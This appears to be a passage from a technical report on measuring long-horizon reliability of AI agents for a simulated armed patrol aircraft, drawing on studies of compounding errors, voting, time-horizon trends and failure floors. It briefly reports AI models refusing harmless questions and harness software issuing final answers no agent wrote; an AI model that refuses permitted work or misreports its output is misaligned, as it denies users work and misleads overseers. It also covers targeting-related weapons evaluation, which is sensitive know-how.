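To learn how failures build up on a patrol, an evaluator should run each simulated scenario several times, in separate batches. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency on the same task. More scenarios improve the estimate of differences between them, and more runs of each improve the estimate of the agent's inconsistency. A program needs both estimates because a crew can avoid a type of patrol that the agent always fails, but can't avoid failures that occur at random on any patrol.

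Each run also needs checkpoints chosen in advance. For example, the simulator could check after one, three and six hours whether the agent has labeled every ship correctly and kept enough fuel to return. If the agent mislabeled a ship in the first hour and wrongly engaged it in the fifth, a final score would date the failure to the fifth hour, but the one-hour checkpoint would show the earlier mislabeling.

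Finally, the evaluator should run the same scenarios at two lengths. The three-hour patrol must match the first half of the six-hour one, with the same ships, weather and scoring. If the agent does worse on the first three hours of the longer patrol, the evaluator can check whether the briefing is responsible by adding a version with the long briefing and the short flight. A test on the scale of Zhao's pilot, with 100 scenarios run eight times at each of two lengths, would take 1,600 simulated patrols. Running half the scenarios at each length would halve the number of patrols but could miss a moderate effect. When Zhao split the existing data this way, the test detected the larger of two effects in every split and the smaller one in 76 percent of them.

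The results could also show whether a mid-mission handover is worthwhile. When Qwen3-8B was given steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate returned to about the level of a short problem. On a patrol, a fresh copy of the agent could take over after three hours with a list of the ships identified so far. Someone would have to check that list first, or the new copy would start with the old copy's labeling errors.

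## Measuring error rates step by step on long runs

An engineer can count the agent's errors at each decision on simulated patrols lasting the full six hours, instead of using a benchmark curve. This gives an error rate per decision, which is the unit of the failure budget. The engineer then doesn't have to estimate how many hours of human work a patrol equals, or assume that the start of a long patrol is as hard as a short one.

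### From one decision to 240

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the run, it completes n steps with probability p^n. If it gets each decision right with 99.9 percent probability, its chance of getting through the patrol's 240 decisions is 0.999^240, or 79 percent. The chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Decisions the agent gets right | Chance of 240 without an error | Decisions before the chance falls below 0.90 |
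|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 79% | 105 |
| 99.956% | 90% | About 240 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 1,053 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent takes the patrol from almost certain to fail to likely to succeed, though the same gain looks small on a benchmark of single questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short benchmarks understate progress. They state that the formula assumes p stays the same throughout the run and the agent never repairs a mistake, but their own experiments show that p changes during a run.

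### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can carry out a plan when it has nothing to work out for itself. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15.

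Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but they did worse the more errors it contained. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations, since a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

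Models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That is good for the patrol, because an agent flying it would probably use such a model. But the experiment covered only mistakes in the written record. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers demonstrated self-conditioning by inserting histories, without an environment that the errors could change. On a real patrol, a wrong turn also puts the aircraft off course, and correcting the transcript doesn't change its position.

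Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 432. If their error rates were constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Sonnet one in 1,900. The patrol's completion requirement allows one error in 2,300 steps. So GPT-5, a 2025 model, made errors rarely enough to meet the requirement, though only on simple sums with all the facts supplied.

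### A geometric law that doesn't fit its own numbers

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on four kinds of artificial task and analyzed 10,664 runs. The paper concludes that success follows a "geometric law", r^H, where r is the reliability per step and H is the number of steps. This is the same compounding formula as before, and it fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

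The paper then uses an average r of 0.61 to project success on longer tasks, but the projections don't follow from the formula.

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 to that power | Reliability per step that the projection implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.0006 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.30 | Less than 0.000001 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.24 | Practically zero | 0.99 |

No single value of r gives these four projections, possibly because Mittal applied the formula to each pairing of model and task separately and then averaged the results. The easy pairings would keep the average up at 100 steps, much as easy tasks flatten a benchmark's success curve.

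An engineer could make the same mistake with patrols. Suppose the agent gets 99.99 percent of decisions right on half the patrols and 99 percent on the other half. Applying the formula to its average of about 99.5 percent gives a 30 percent chance of completing a patrol. The true figure is 53 percent, because the agent completes 98 percent of the easy patrols and 9 percent of the hard ones. The engineer has to apply the formula to each kind of patrol before averaging the results.

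Mittal's own data also show that r isn't constant. On long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The decline was steepest on a task that required the agent to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two and four links, and succeeded 87 percent of the time with eight. At a constant error rate per step, it would have succeeded 76 percent of the time with sixteen, but its actual success rate was 13 percent. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so there were probably only about 15 runs at each length, and most of the models were old or small by 2026 standards. The figures are therefore a poor guide to current agents, but they show that a test at eight steps can fail to reveal a sharp drop in success at sixteen.

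The two studies differ on whether a shorter history helps. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by letting the model see only its most recent turns, but when Mittal shortened the history, success fell faster as tasks grew longer. In the running-total task, the last total contains everything the model needs, so deleting older turns removes mistakes and little useful information. But a patrol agent needs some of its older history, such as which ships it has already identified. It is safest to test the agent with the same memory it will have in service.

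### Human hours and agent steps

The formula must use the number of steps the agent takes, and human working time is a bad substitute for it. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) recorded agent steps and human working time for each of 396 tasks. Document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25.

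Ten open models attempted these tasks in a total of 23,392 runs. Software scores, which included credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. Document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An engineer who knew only how long the tasks take humans would have expected both scores to fall by similar amounts.

In the data from Khanal and colleagues, success mostly falls more slowly than a constant error rate would predict, although they also claim that it falls faster. They assume that a "long" task, of 30 minutes to two hours, has about four times as many steps as a short one. The models completed 76.3 percent of short tasks on average, so the baseline for long tasks is 0.763^4, or 34 percent, but the models completed 50.5 percent. Eight of the ten models beat their individual baselines. The factor of four is a guess based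 on human time, although the study had estimated the number of agent steps for every task and could have used those estimates.

### Different decisions fail at different times

A single error rate for the whole patrol can also hide which decisions are getting worse. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row with its reasoning turned off. The model had to keep count of the records, add two numbers from each, and recognize any record it had already seen.

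In 20 runs, the model never lost count. It made errors in processing the current record at a fairly steady rate of about 4 per 1,000 steps. But its rate of first errors in recognizing old records rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half of the run to 11 in the second, partly because repeats separated by 150 or 300 records could occur only late in the run. The model also mistook new records for old ones once before step 200 and 39 times afterwards.

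Recognizing a ship seen two hours earlier is a similar task. Suppose an agent made exactly the allowed 4.4 errors per 10,000 decisions for the first three hours of a patrol, then erred six times as often. It would pass a three-hour test but complete only about 69 percent of six-hour patrols.

Serval found a simple remedy for one kind of error. When the experiment changed the count in the model's previous answer, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps every time. On the patrol, ordinary software could repeat the aircraft's fuel and position to the agent before every decision.

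### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model to complete a task for which p^n is practically zero. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

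The system split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, a fresh copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini received a standard strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to give the next move and the new position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because very long answers were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for short ones. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

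If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the vote gives the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are the same. The table shows the result for a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

| Lead required | Wrong decisions after voting | Chance of 240 right in a row | Chance of 1,048,575 right in a row |
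|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 79% | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 99.98% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | Over 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The patrol's limit is one wrong attack in two million engagement decisions. If an agent errs once in 1,000 decisions, requiring a three-vote lead would in theory make the rate of wrong attacks 500 times lower than that limit, even without a guard.

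That holds only if the errors differ from run to run. Suppose a tenth of the agent's errors come from images that it misreads almost every time, and that such images appear in one engagement decision in 10,000. Voting can't correct these errors, so the system makes wrong attacks at 200 times the allowed rate. Voting can also make errors more likely: if the agent is right about an image only 30 percent of the time, requiring a three-vote lead raises the error rate on that image from 70 to 93 percent.

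Errors on the puzzle were mostly independent, but not entirely. Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 of the steps twice and found none that went wrong both times. At one error in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, so this check would have caught a model that always repeated its mistakes, but it had about a one in three chance of missing a model that repeated a tenth of them. In the full run, one step took 18 votes to settle, and the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than we would expect if errors were independent, especially before the researchers discarded suspicious answers.

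Sinha and colleagues had tried majority voting on their running totals and found only a marginal gain. Their votes were all based on the same history, including any earlier mistakes, while each vote on the puzzle was based only on the current position. That may account for some of the difference.

### Which patrol decisions could use voting

Voting works on the puzzle because each move depends only on the current position, a known procedure gives the right answer, and a new attempt usually doesn't repeat the previous mistake. The position is also known exactly, and a program can immediately check whether two answers match. Few patrol decisions have all of these properties.

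| Decision | Can it stand alone? | Is there a known procedure? | Would errors differ between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that there is enough fuel to return | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Turning a radioed order into coordinates | Usually | Mostly | Often, unless the order is ambiguous |
| Replanning the route around a storm | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Recognizing a ship seen two hours ago | No | No | Probably not |
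| Identifying a ship in a blurred image | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Deciding whether to attack | No, if it relies on earlier labels | Only in part | Probably not |

These entries are judgments that a program would have to test. Voting suits the fuel check best, but a few lines of ordinary code could do that check without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues concede that ordinary code could also solve their puzzle. Voting is most useful for jobs that require understanding language but have a definite answer, such as reading an order.

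Voting or ordinary code could still help a lot with completing the mission. If they made 200 of the 240 decisions practically free of errors, the other 40 could share the whole error budget. Their allowed error rate would rise about sixfold, to one in 380 decisions. The engagement decisions would gain little, because voters looking at the same blurred ship can make the same mistake, as can an agent and its guard.

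### Scoring the runs

To measure these error rates for the patrol, an evaluator should use the simulator's own record of ships, fuel and position to score every decision that could ruin the mission if left uncorrected. A language model is a less reliable judge, particularly of long runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models' accuracy in finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs. A change in the judge's error rate on longer runs could therefore be mistaken for a change in the agent's.

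Each kind of decision needs its own score. Serval had to rescore all the runs because it had at first given every answer a single label, so a wrong count hid any other mistake in the same answer.

The evaluator should also separate new errors from inherited ones. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, the most common type of error in long runs was a step that was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result. If the agent mislabels a ship in the first hour and reasons correctly from that label until the fifth, it has made one error, and counting each later use of the label as another would make the error rate appear to climb. The original error may also have occurred much earlier in the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs and found that the typical fault entered 18 percent of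 the way through, which would be around the 43rd decision on the patrol.

Some patrols will fail even though the agent made no wrong decision. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the agent. In nearly all of these runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A commercial model that discusses targets could easily set off such a filter. These patrols count against mission completion, and leaving them out would overstate the agent's reliability. Khanal and colleagues found a related bias: some models used up their daily quota on short tasks and never reached the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15 percent.

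To give credit for recovery, the evaluator should record each error and whether the agent repaired it. A new plan alone doesn't count as a repair. Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 failed runs, but none of the responses fully removed the wrong belief or plan behind it. An evaluator can't estimate a recovery rate from these runs, because runs in which the agent recovered completely wouldn't be among the failures. An AI model labeled the runs, and no human checked a sample of the labels.

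*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 71.9 percent of errors on average in successful runs and 37.8 percent in unsuccessful ones. Allowing for recovery would raise the patrol's limit from 4.4 errors per 10,000 decisions to about 16 at the higher rate and about 7 at the lower. The engineer needs the share of mission-ruining errors that the agent repairs across all patrols. Neither rate measures this, because the runs were sorted by outcome and recovering from errors is part of what makes a run successful.

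### Testing whether errors increase or repeat

A hundred simulated patrols contain 24,000 decisions. An agent exactly at its completion allowance would make about ten uncorrected errors in them, enough to roughly estimate the average error rate but not to plot in detail how it changes from step to step. The same patrols contain only 200 engagement decisions, far too few to test a limit of one error in two million.

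To see whether errors become more frequent, the evaluator can fit a model of the hazard h at decision t:

ln(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + effects of the scenario and the type of decision

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a model of this form to study the step at which agents ended a 20-step episode. If α_t increases with t, so does the risk. Ten errors are too few to estimate 240 values of α, so the evaluator would compare the first three hours with the last three, or fly many more patrols. Errors tend to cluster within patrols, so the evaluator should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole patrols, as Serval did with whole runs.

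This comparison can mislead if ship recognition comes up mostly in the later hours, because the rate will rise even though the agent is no worse at any one job. The scenarios should therefore include each type of decision both early and late. The comparison can also hide a real increase in the hazard rate, because hard patrols tend to fail early. Counting all new errors, including those after the first, on the same set of scenarios avoids this problem. Running the scenarios at two lengths would also help, since in Zhao's arithmetic experiments a longer problem could make even the early steps harder.

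If the rate rises, the evaluator can check whether earlier mistakes are the cause by starting some patrols at the halfway point with a mistake already made and others without one. The simulated world has to match the agent's log, so if the log includes a wrong turn, the aircraft should start in the wrong place.

To find out whether errors repeat, the evaluator must save everything the agent had available at a decision, including its history and the sensor images, and rerun that decision many times. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* likewise recommends repeated runs of identical tasks. The evaluator should rerun every decision that went wrong, and also a sample of those that went right, because the agent may have been lucky. If a decision that went wrong once goes right in 99 of 100 reruns, voting will probably fix it, but if it goes wrong in 60, voting will make an error more likely.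 The engineer can then apply the voting formula to each saved decision's error rate and average the results, rather than mistakenly averaging the error rates first.

If an error repeats, the next step is to try a different input, such as a reworded briefing or an image from another angle. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts for the same purpose. If the agent then identifies the ship correctly, the aircraft could fly a second pass before the agent votes. If the agent still gets the ship wrong, the program needs a guard that relies on other information, or a rule that takes that kind of decision away from the agent.

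## Whether time-horizon trends carry over to rare failures

If testing shows that an agent is too unreliable for the patrol, the program could wait for a better one. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, Faisal reports in an article on the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. At that pace, a time horizon grows tenfold in a year. But the trend may not show how long the program would have to wait, because it describes tasks that agents often fail, while the patrol's strictest limit allows a particular failure only once in a million missions.

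The doubling time looks fairly solid. It was about seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and growth has sped up. When ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the trend with different treatments of the human task times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. But METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which might bias the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

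### Why higher success rates might follow

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to keep pace because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends. On the log-logistic curve, this would happen if the shape parameter β were the same for every model. The 99 and 99.9999 percent horizons would then double whenever the 50 percent horizon doubled.

Some evidence supports a common shape. Hamilton's shape values for the Weibull curve hardly changed from model to model. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's standard fit, which gives each model its own shape, with a version that uses one shape for all 26 models. The common shape predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. But in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry suggests that estimating a separate shape for each model adds enough noise to outweigh the benefit. A common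 shape could therefore predict best even if the true shapes differed somewhat.

Even if the curve's shape stays fixed, doubling the 50 percent horizon halves rare failures only if the hazard rate is constant. On the log-logistic curve, each doubling multiplies the odds of failing a given task by 2^(−β). For the example agent, with a β of about 0.60, that cuts rare failures by about 34 percent. On the Weibull curve, the cut is 29 percent. Making failures ten times rarer would take about 12 months with a constant hazard rate, 20 months on the log-logistic curve and 24 months on the Weibull curve.

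### How long the patrol's limits would take

To calculate how long the example agent would need to reach one failure in a million patrols, we treat the patrol as a single six-hour task and keep the shape of each curve fixed. We also count every failure against the limit, although the real limit covers only wrong engagements, because a time horizon doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure.

With a constant hazard rate, the agent would need a 50 percent horizon of 6 × ln 2 / 0.000001, or about 4.2 million hours. That is roughly 104,000 times its present horizon of 40 hours, or about 17 doublings. The table gives the waiting times for all three curves if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

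| Curve | Wait for 90% success | Wait for 99% | Wait for 99.9999% | Horizon needed for 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | None | 1 year | 5 years (17 doublings) | 4.2 million hours |
| Log-logistic | 9 months | 2.5 years | 9 years (30 doublings) | 55 billion hours |
| Weibull | 10 months | 2.9 years | 11 years (37 doublings) | 4.4 trillion hours |

On an optimistic reading of this table, the agent would meet the completion requirement within a year and would fail only once in a million patrols within about a decade. If growth returned to its earlier pace of doubling every seven months, the waits in the fourth column would be about 10, 18 and 21 years.

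Nobody should plan around those dates, because it is impossible to time a person on tasks as long as those in the last column. At 2,000 working hours a year, 4.2 million hours is about 2,100 years of work for one person, and 4.4 trillion hours is more than two billion years. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes, and in May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. About eight doublings separate those two figures. The calculation extends the trend by at least twice as many doublings, and by more than four times as many on the Weibull curve.

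Part of the calculation can be tested. If the curve relating success to task length keeps a fixed shape, failures on six-hour tasks, or on one-minute tasks, should fall by a predictable fraction each time the time horizon doubles.

### Signs that the shape changes

Two Claude models show how wrong that prediction could be. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, which is about a year newer, the 50 percent horizon grew twelvefold, from 59 minutes to about 12 hours, but the 80 percent horizon grew less than fivefold, from 15 minutes to about 70. On log-logistic curves through these points, the 99 percent horizon fell by half, from about 38 seconds to 19.

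Opus 4.6's shorter measured 99 percent horizon doesn't show that it was worse than Sonnet at very short tasks. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements, and errors in the recorded task lengths can flatten the curve of success rate against task length, which shortens the estimated 99 percent horizon. With METR's rough correction for those errors, the 99 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about 71 seconds, nearly twice the uncorrected figure for Sonnet. An engineer can't tell from these data whether the 99 percent horizon rose or fell during a year in which the 50 percent horizon grew twelvefold.

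*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* presents a longer series, in which the fitted slopes of AI models have been moving towards the flatter slope of METR's human results, though the trend is noisy even among OpenAI's models alone. A flatter curve lowers the failure rate on long tasks but raises it on short ones. If the example agent's successor had four times the horizon but a slope β of 0.50 instead of 0.60, its failure rate would fall from 24 to 16 percent on six-hour tasks but rise slightly, from 0.9 to 1.0 percent, on one-minute tasks. The successor could therefore be the worse choice for a patrol made up of many short decisions.

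Doublings of the time horizon may also reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the simpler of their two models, a given gain in ability divides the odds of failure by the same factor on every task, so the first increase would cut the odds of failure on easy tasks by a much smaller factor than the second.

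The 50 percent horizon can also grow because of tasks that an agent completes only some of the time. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably. Even the 80 percent trend is disputed outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

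### What a failure floor would do

A failure floor would eventually stop the failure rate from falling, even if the curve's shape never changed, because a longer time horizon doesn't lower the floor. The next table applies METR's trial floor of 0.5 percent to the example agent on six-hour tasks, using the log-logistic curve.

| Doublings | Time at 3.6 months each | Failure rate without a floor | Failure rate with a 0.5% floor |
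|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Now | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 3 years | 0.49% | 0.99% |
| 20 | 6 years | 0.008% | 0.51% |
| 30 | 9 years | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

For the first few years, the two columns are so close that an evaluator with a few hundred tasks couldn't tell the agents apart. After nine years, the agent whose failure rate has a floor fails 5,000 times as often as the limit of one in a million allows.

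How much the floor matters also depends on whether it applies to the whole patrol or to each decision. If the whole patrol has a floor of 0.5 percent, the agent can complete up to 99.5 percent of patrols, which easily meets the completion requirement. If each of the 240 decisions has that floor and any error ruins the mission, the agent can complete at most 30 percent. It would also err on engagement decisions at least 10,000 times as often as the allowed one in two million.

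A floor on the failure rate can fall over time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 1.9 percent of runs on simple, harmless questions, while its successor, Fable 5.2, refused in 0.6 percent. Developers can reduce such refusals by changing how they train or filter a model. Those changes may have little to do with improving performance on long tasks, so the doubling time can't be used to predict how fast this part of the floor will fall.

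### Real failures and faulty tests

Faulty benchmark tasks can also make an agent's failure rate appear to have a floor. The fix is then to repair the tasks, and the agent's real failure rate could be far lower than its score suggests.

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took unusual care to remove bad questions. They wrote simple problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and grouped each with close variants. They discarded the groups whose original question too few people could solve, which left 251. A quality check then removed 115 of these, nearly half, for defects such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers.

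The researchers had an AI model audit the remaining failures, and it flagged only 3 percent as possibly correct answers. That is about 0.3 percent of all runs, which is low for a benchmark but 3,000 times the patrol's limit. More questions of the same quality would never reveal a failure rate of one in a million, because scoring errors would greatly outnumber real failures.

Many models can fail the same question because they share a real weakness, even when the question is sound. In one group of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three variants had 11 failures in total. People had checked the variant that most models failed and found it clear and correctly answered. Someone therefore has to examine each failure before deciding whether it belongs in the floor.

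### Whether consistency is catching up

Researchers disagree about whether reliability is improving as fast as average success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two agent benchmarks. They used 12 measures, including whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs and whether it copes with reworded instructions. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

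That finding is less informative about rare failures than it sounds. The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which an agent passes a task. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, because its results never vary. If it improves until it passes 90 percent of runs, its score drops to 0.64. An agent that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent makes a tenth as many errors, but its score rises only from 0.96 to 0.996. Consistency in this sense can stagnate while failures fall, and it would barely change with the improvements that the patrol needs.

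Rabanser and colleagues call safety violations a "tail phenomenon" and leave them out of the overall score, so that good average behavior doesn't hide catastrophes that an agent causes 1 percent of the time.

Kelly and colleagues measured consistency more directly by running 18 models six times on each of 544 questions, arranged in 136 groups of four. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86 percent when a group counted as solved only if the model got all four questions right on four out of four tries.

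Much of that drop is arithmetic. The five models averaged about 97 percent on single tries. If every try were independent, they would get all 16 answers right only about 60 percent of the time. If each model always got a given question right or always got it wrong, the figure would be about 88 percent. The actual 86 percent is close to the second case, so the leading models mostly fail on the same questions each time. This pattern is weaker across all 18 models, where repeated failures account for about half of the shortfall and questions with mixed results account for the rest.

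Newer versions do much better on the stricter test, as comparisons within four model lines show.

| Older and newer version | Failures on a single try | Groups not solved consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.2%, then 2.2% | 16.6%, then 7.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.9%, then 2.7% | 20.9%, then 13.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 14.3%, then 6.6% | 50.3%, then 26.3% |
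| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.2%, then 12.9% | 55.3%, then 43.2% |

Inconsistency fell by a larger fraction than single-try failures did in the two OpenAI lines, and by a similar fraction in the Claude and Gemini lines. The confidence intervals are wide, especially for the small differences between the best models, but there is no sign here that consistency stayed flat while accuracy improved.

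GPT-6.2 Astra's results are also consistent with an error rate approaching a floor. Its predecessor got about 2 percent of questions wrong on all four tries and had mixed results on another 3.1 percent. The newer version cut the mixed results to 0.4 percent but still got about 2 percent wrong every time. Faulty questions probably don't explain most of these repeated failures, unless the audit missed many. But the 2 percent figure overstates how often the model would fail ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

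For a patrol, the type of error matters too. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning helped little with those. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, the share of groups it solved consistently fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision. So a program can't count on longer reasoning to fix a misidentified ship. Newer models may help, since GPT-6 Astra solved 74 percent of the vision groups consistently and GPT-6.2 Astra solved 90 percent.

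Failures were also hard to predict from similar cases. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one of them. A small change, such as a different layout, could cause an error. An agent that handles one simulated encounter with a fishing boat perfectly may still fail when the boat is at a different angle, and a crew would have no obvious way to recognize the dangerous case in advance.

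Working without tools, individual human raters got 91 percent of the final original questions right, and the reviewer attributed all of their misses to human error. The best models scored higher than they did on average. That supports using such models for some of the patrol's routine decisions, but it doesn't establish a one-in-a-million failure rate for either people or models.

### What a planner can infer at each success rate

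Planners have years of measurements at the 80 percent success level, so they can reasonably expect horizons there to keep growing over the next few doublings. The patrol's 0.90 completion requirement is only slightly outside the measured range. A program could schedule a new test in about a year, when the fixed-shape curves suggest that a successor to the example agent might pass. The program should allow extra time in case the 80 percent horizon lags behind the 50 percent one, as it did between the two Claude models.

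It is reasonable to expect the 99 percent horizon to lengthen, because newer models are answering simple questions more consistently, but the rate is unknown. Between the same two Claude models, that horizon could have halved or nearly doubled, so a planner should ask for a direct measurement of each new model instead of applying the 3.6-month doubling time.

The trend doesn't support a forecast of whether or when agents will reach 99.9999 percent reliability. Even if total failures fell in line with the trend, wrong engagements might not. Half of the failed o1 runs that METR sorted by cause ended because the agent gave up too early. A successor that never gave up early could have half as many failures but just as many reasoning errors. It might even make more, since it would keep working where the older agent had stopped.

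### How to tell whether rare failures are falling

An evaluator could answer part of the question with a fixed set of tasks that the current agent fails about 1 percent of the time. For the patrol, these could be 3,000 varied decisions from simulated flights, of which the current agent would fail about 30. The evaluator would keep the set private so that developers can't train on it, then test each new model on the same decisions and also measure its 50 percent time horizon.

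If the log-logistic curve keeps its shape, four doublings of the horizon, or about 14 months, should reduce the 30 failures to about six. If half of the original failures came from a floor of 0.5 percent, about 18 would remain, which is far enough from six to distinguish the two cases. A count of 18 could also mean that the curve had become flatter, so the evaluator would need to check whether the count stops falling in later models or keeps falling slowly.

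This requires much more accurate scoring than usual. At the rate Kelly and colleagues found, scoring errors alone would add about nine false failures to 3,000 runs, which would look like part of a floor in the failure rate. With only about 30 failures, people can check each one by hand. They should also check a sample of the passes, because an undetected misidentification is worse for a weapon than a false alarm. Counting misidentified targets separately from missed waypoints would show whether the dangerous errors are falling along with the rest.

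The same comparison for an agent that fails once in a million decisions would require about 30 million varied decisions for each model.

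## Carrying a score from software tasks to an uncrewed mission

Before applying a software benchmark to the patrol, an engineer must decide how much human work the patrol contains. The aircraft flies for six hours, but a trained operator might need about five seconds for each of the 240 decisions, or 20 minutes in all. The table shows the example agent's chance of success under three ways of counting that work, on the two curves that match both of its horizons.

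| How the engineer counts the patrol | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| One task of six hours | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One task of 20 minutes | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 240 separate tasks of five seconds | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The mission meets the requirement of 0.90 only if the 20 minutes count as a single task. Splitting them into 240 five-second tasks gives a much lower reliability because the curves are so flat. On the log-logistic curve, the agent fails one 20-minute task in 19 and one five-second task in 485. The five-second task is 240 times shorter, but the agent is only 26 times less likely to fail it and has to pass all 240.

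### Which count suits which mission

The six-hour count suits a mission that would keep a person busy the whole time, with later work building on earlier work. An example is following several boats through a crowded strait and working out which of them are cooperating.

The 20-minute count suits a long flight that is mostly waiting. An autopilot holds the course, and the agent makes short decisions that depend on one another, such as whether it has already identified a ship. The count of 240 tasks suits a batch of unrelated judgments, such as checking 240 photographs of a pipeline for leaks. This matches METR's rule that work that could be split among many people counts as many short tasks rather than one long one.

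An engineer can decide between the last two by asking how much briefing a relief operator would need. The decisions belong to one task if the briefing would be long, and they are separate if anyone could make the next decision after reading a single page. The patrol is probably a mixture, so its figure would lie between 0.61 and 0.95, a range that includes the requirement.

The engineer must also choose the right person to time. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who know much less about a project than its regular staff. The equivalent for the patrol is a qualified operator who has never seen this stretch of sea. If that operator needs 15 seconds per decision instead of five, the agent's chance of success falls from 0.95 to 0.90 when the patrol counts as one task, and from 0.61 to 0.38 when it counts as 240 tasks.

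Small timing errors may matter less than this suggests if the patrol counts as one task. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The patrol's decisions would total 2 to 30 minutes if each took an operator 0.5 to 7.5 seconds. But nobody has shown that the finding also holds for flying decisions.

### The same method in other domains

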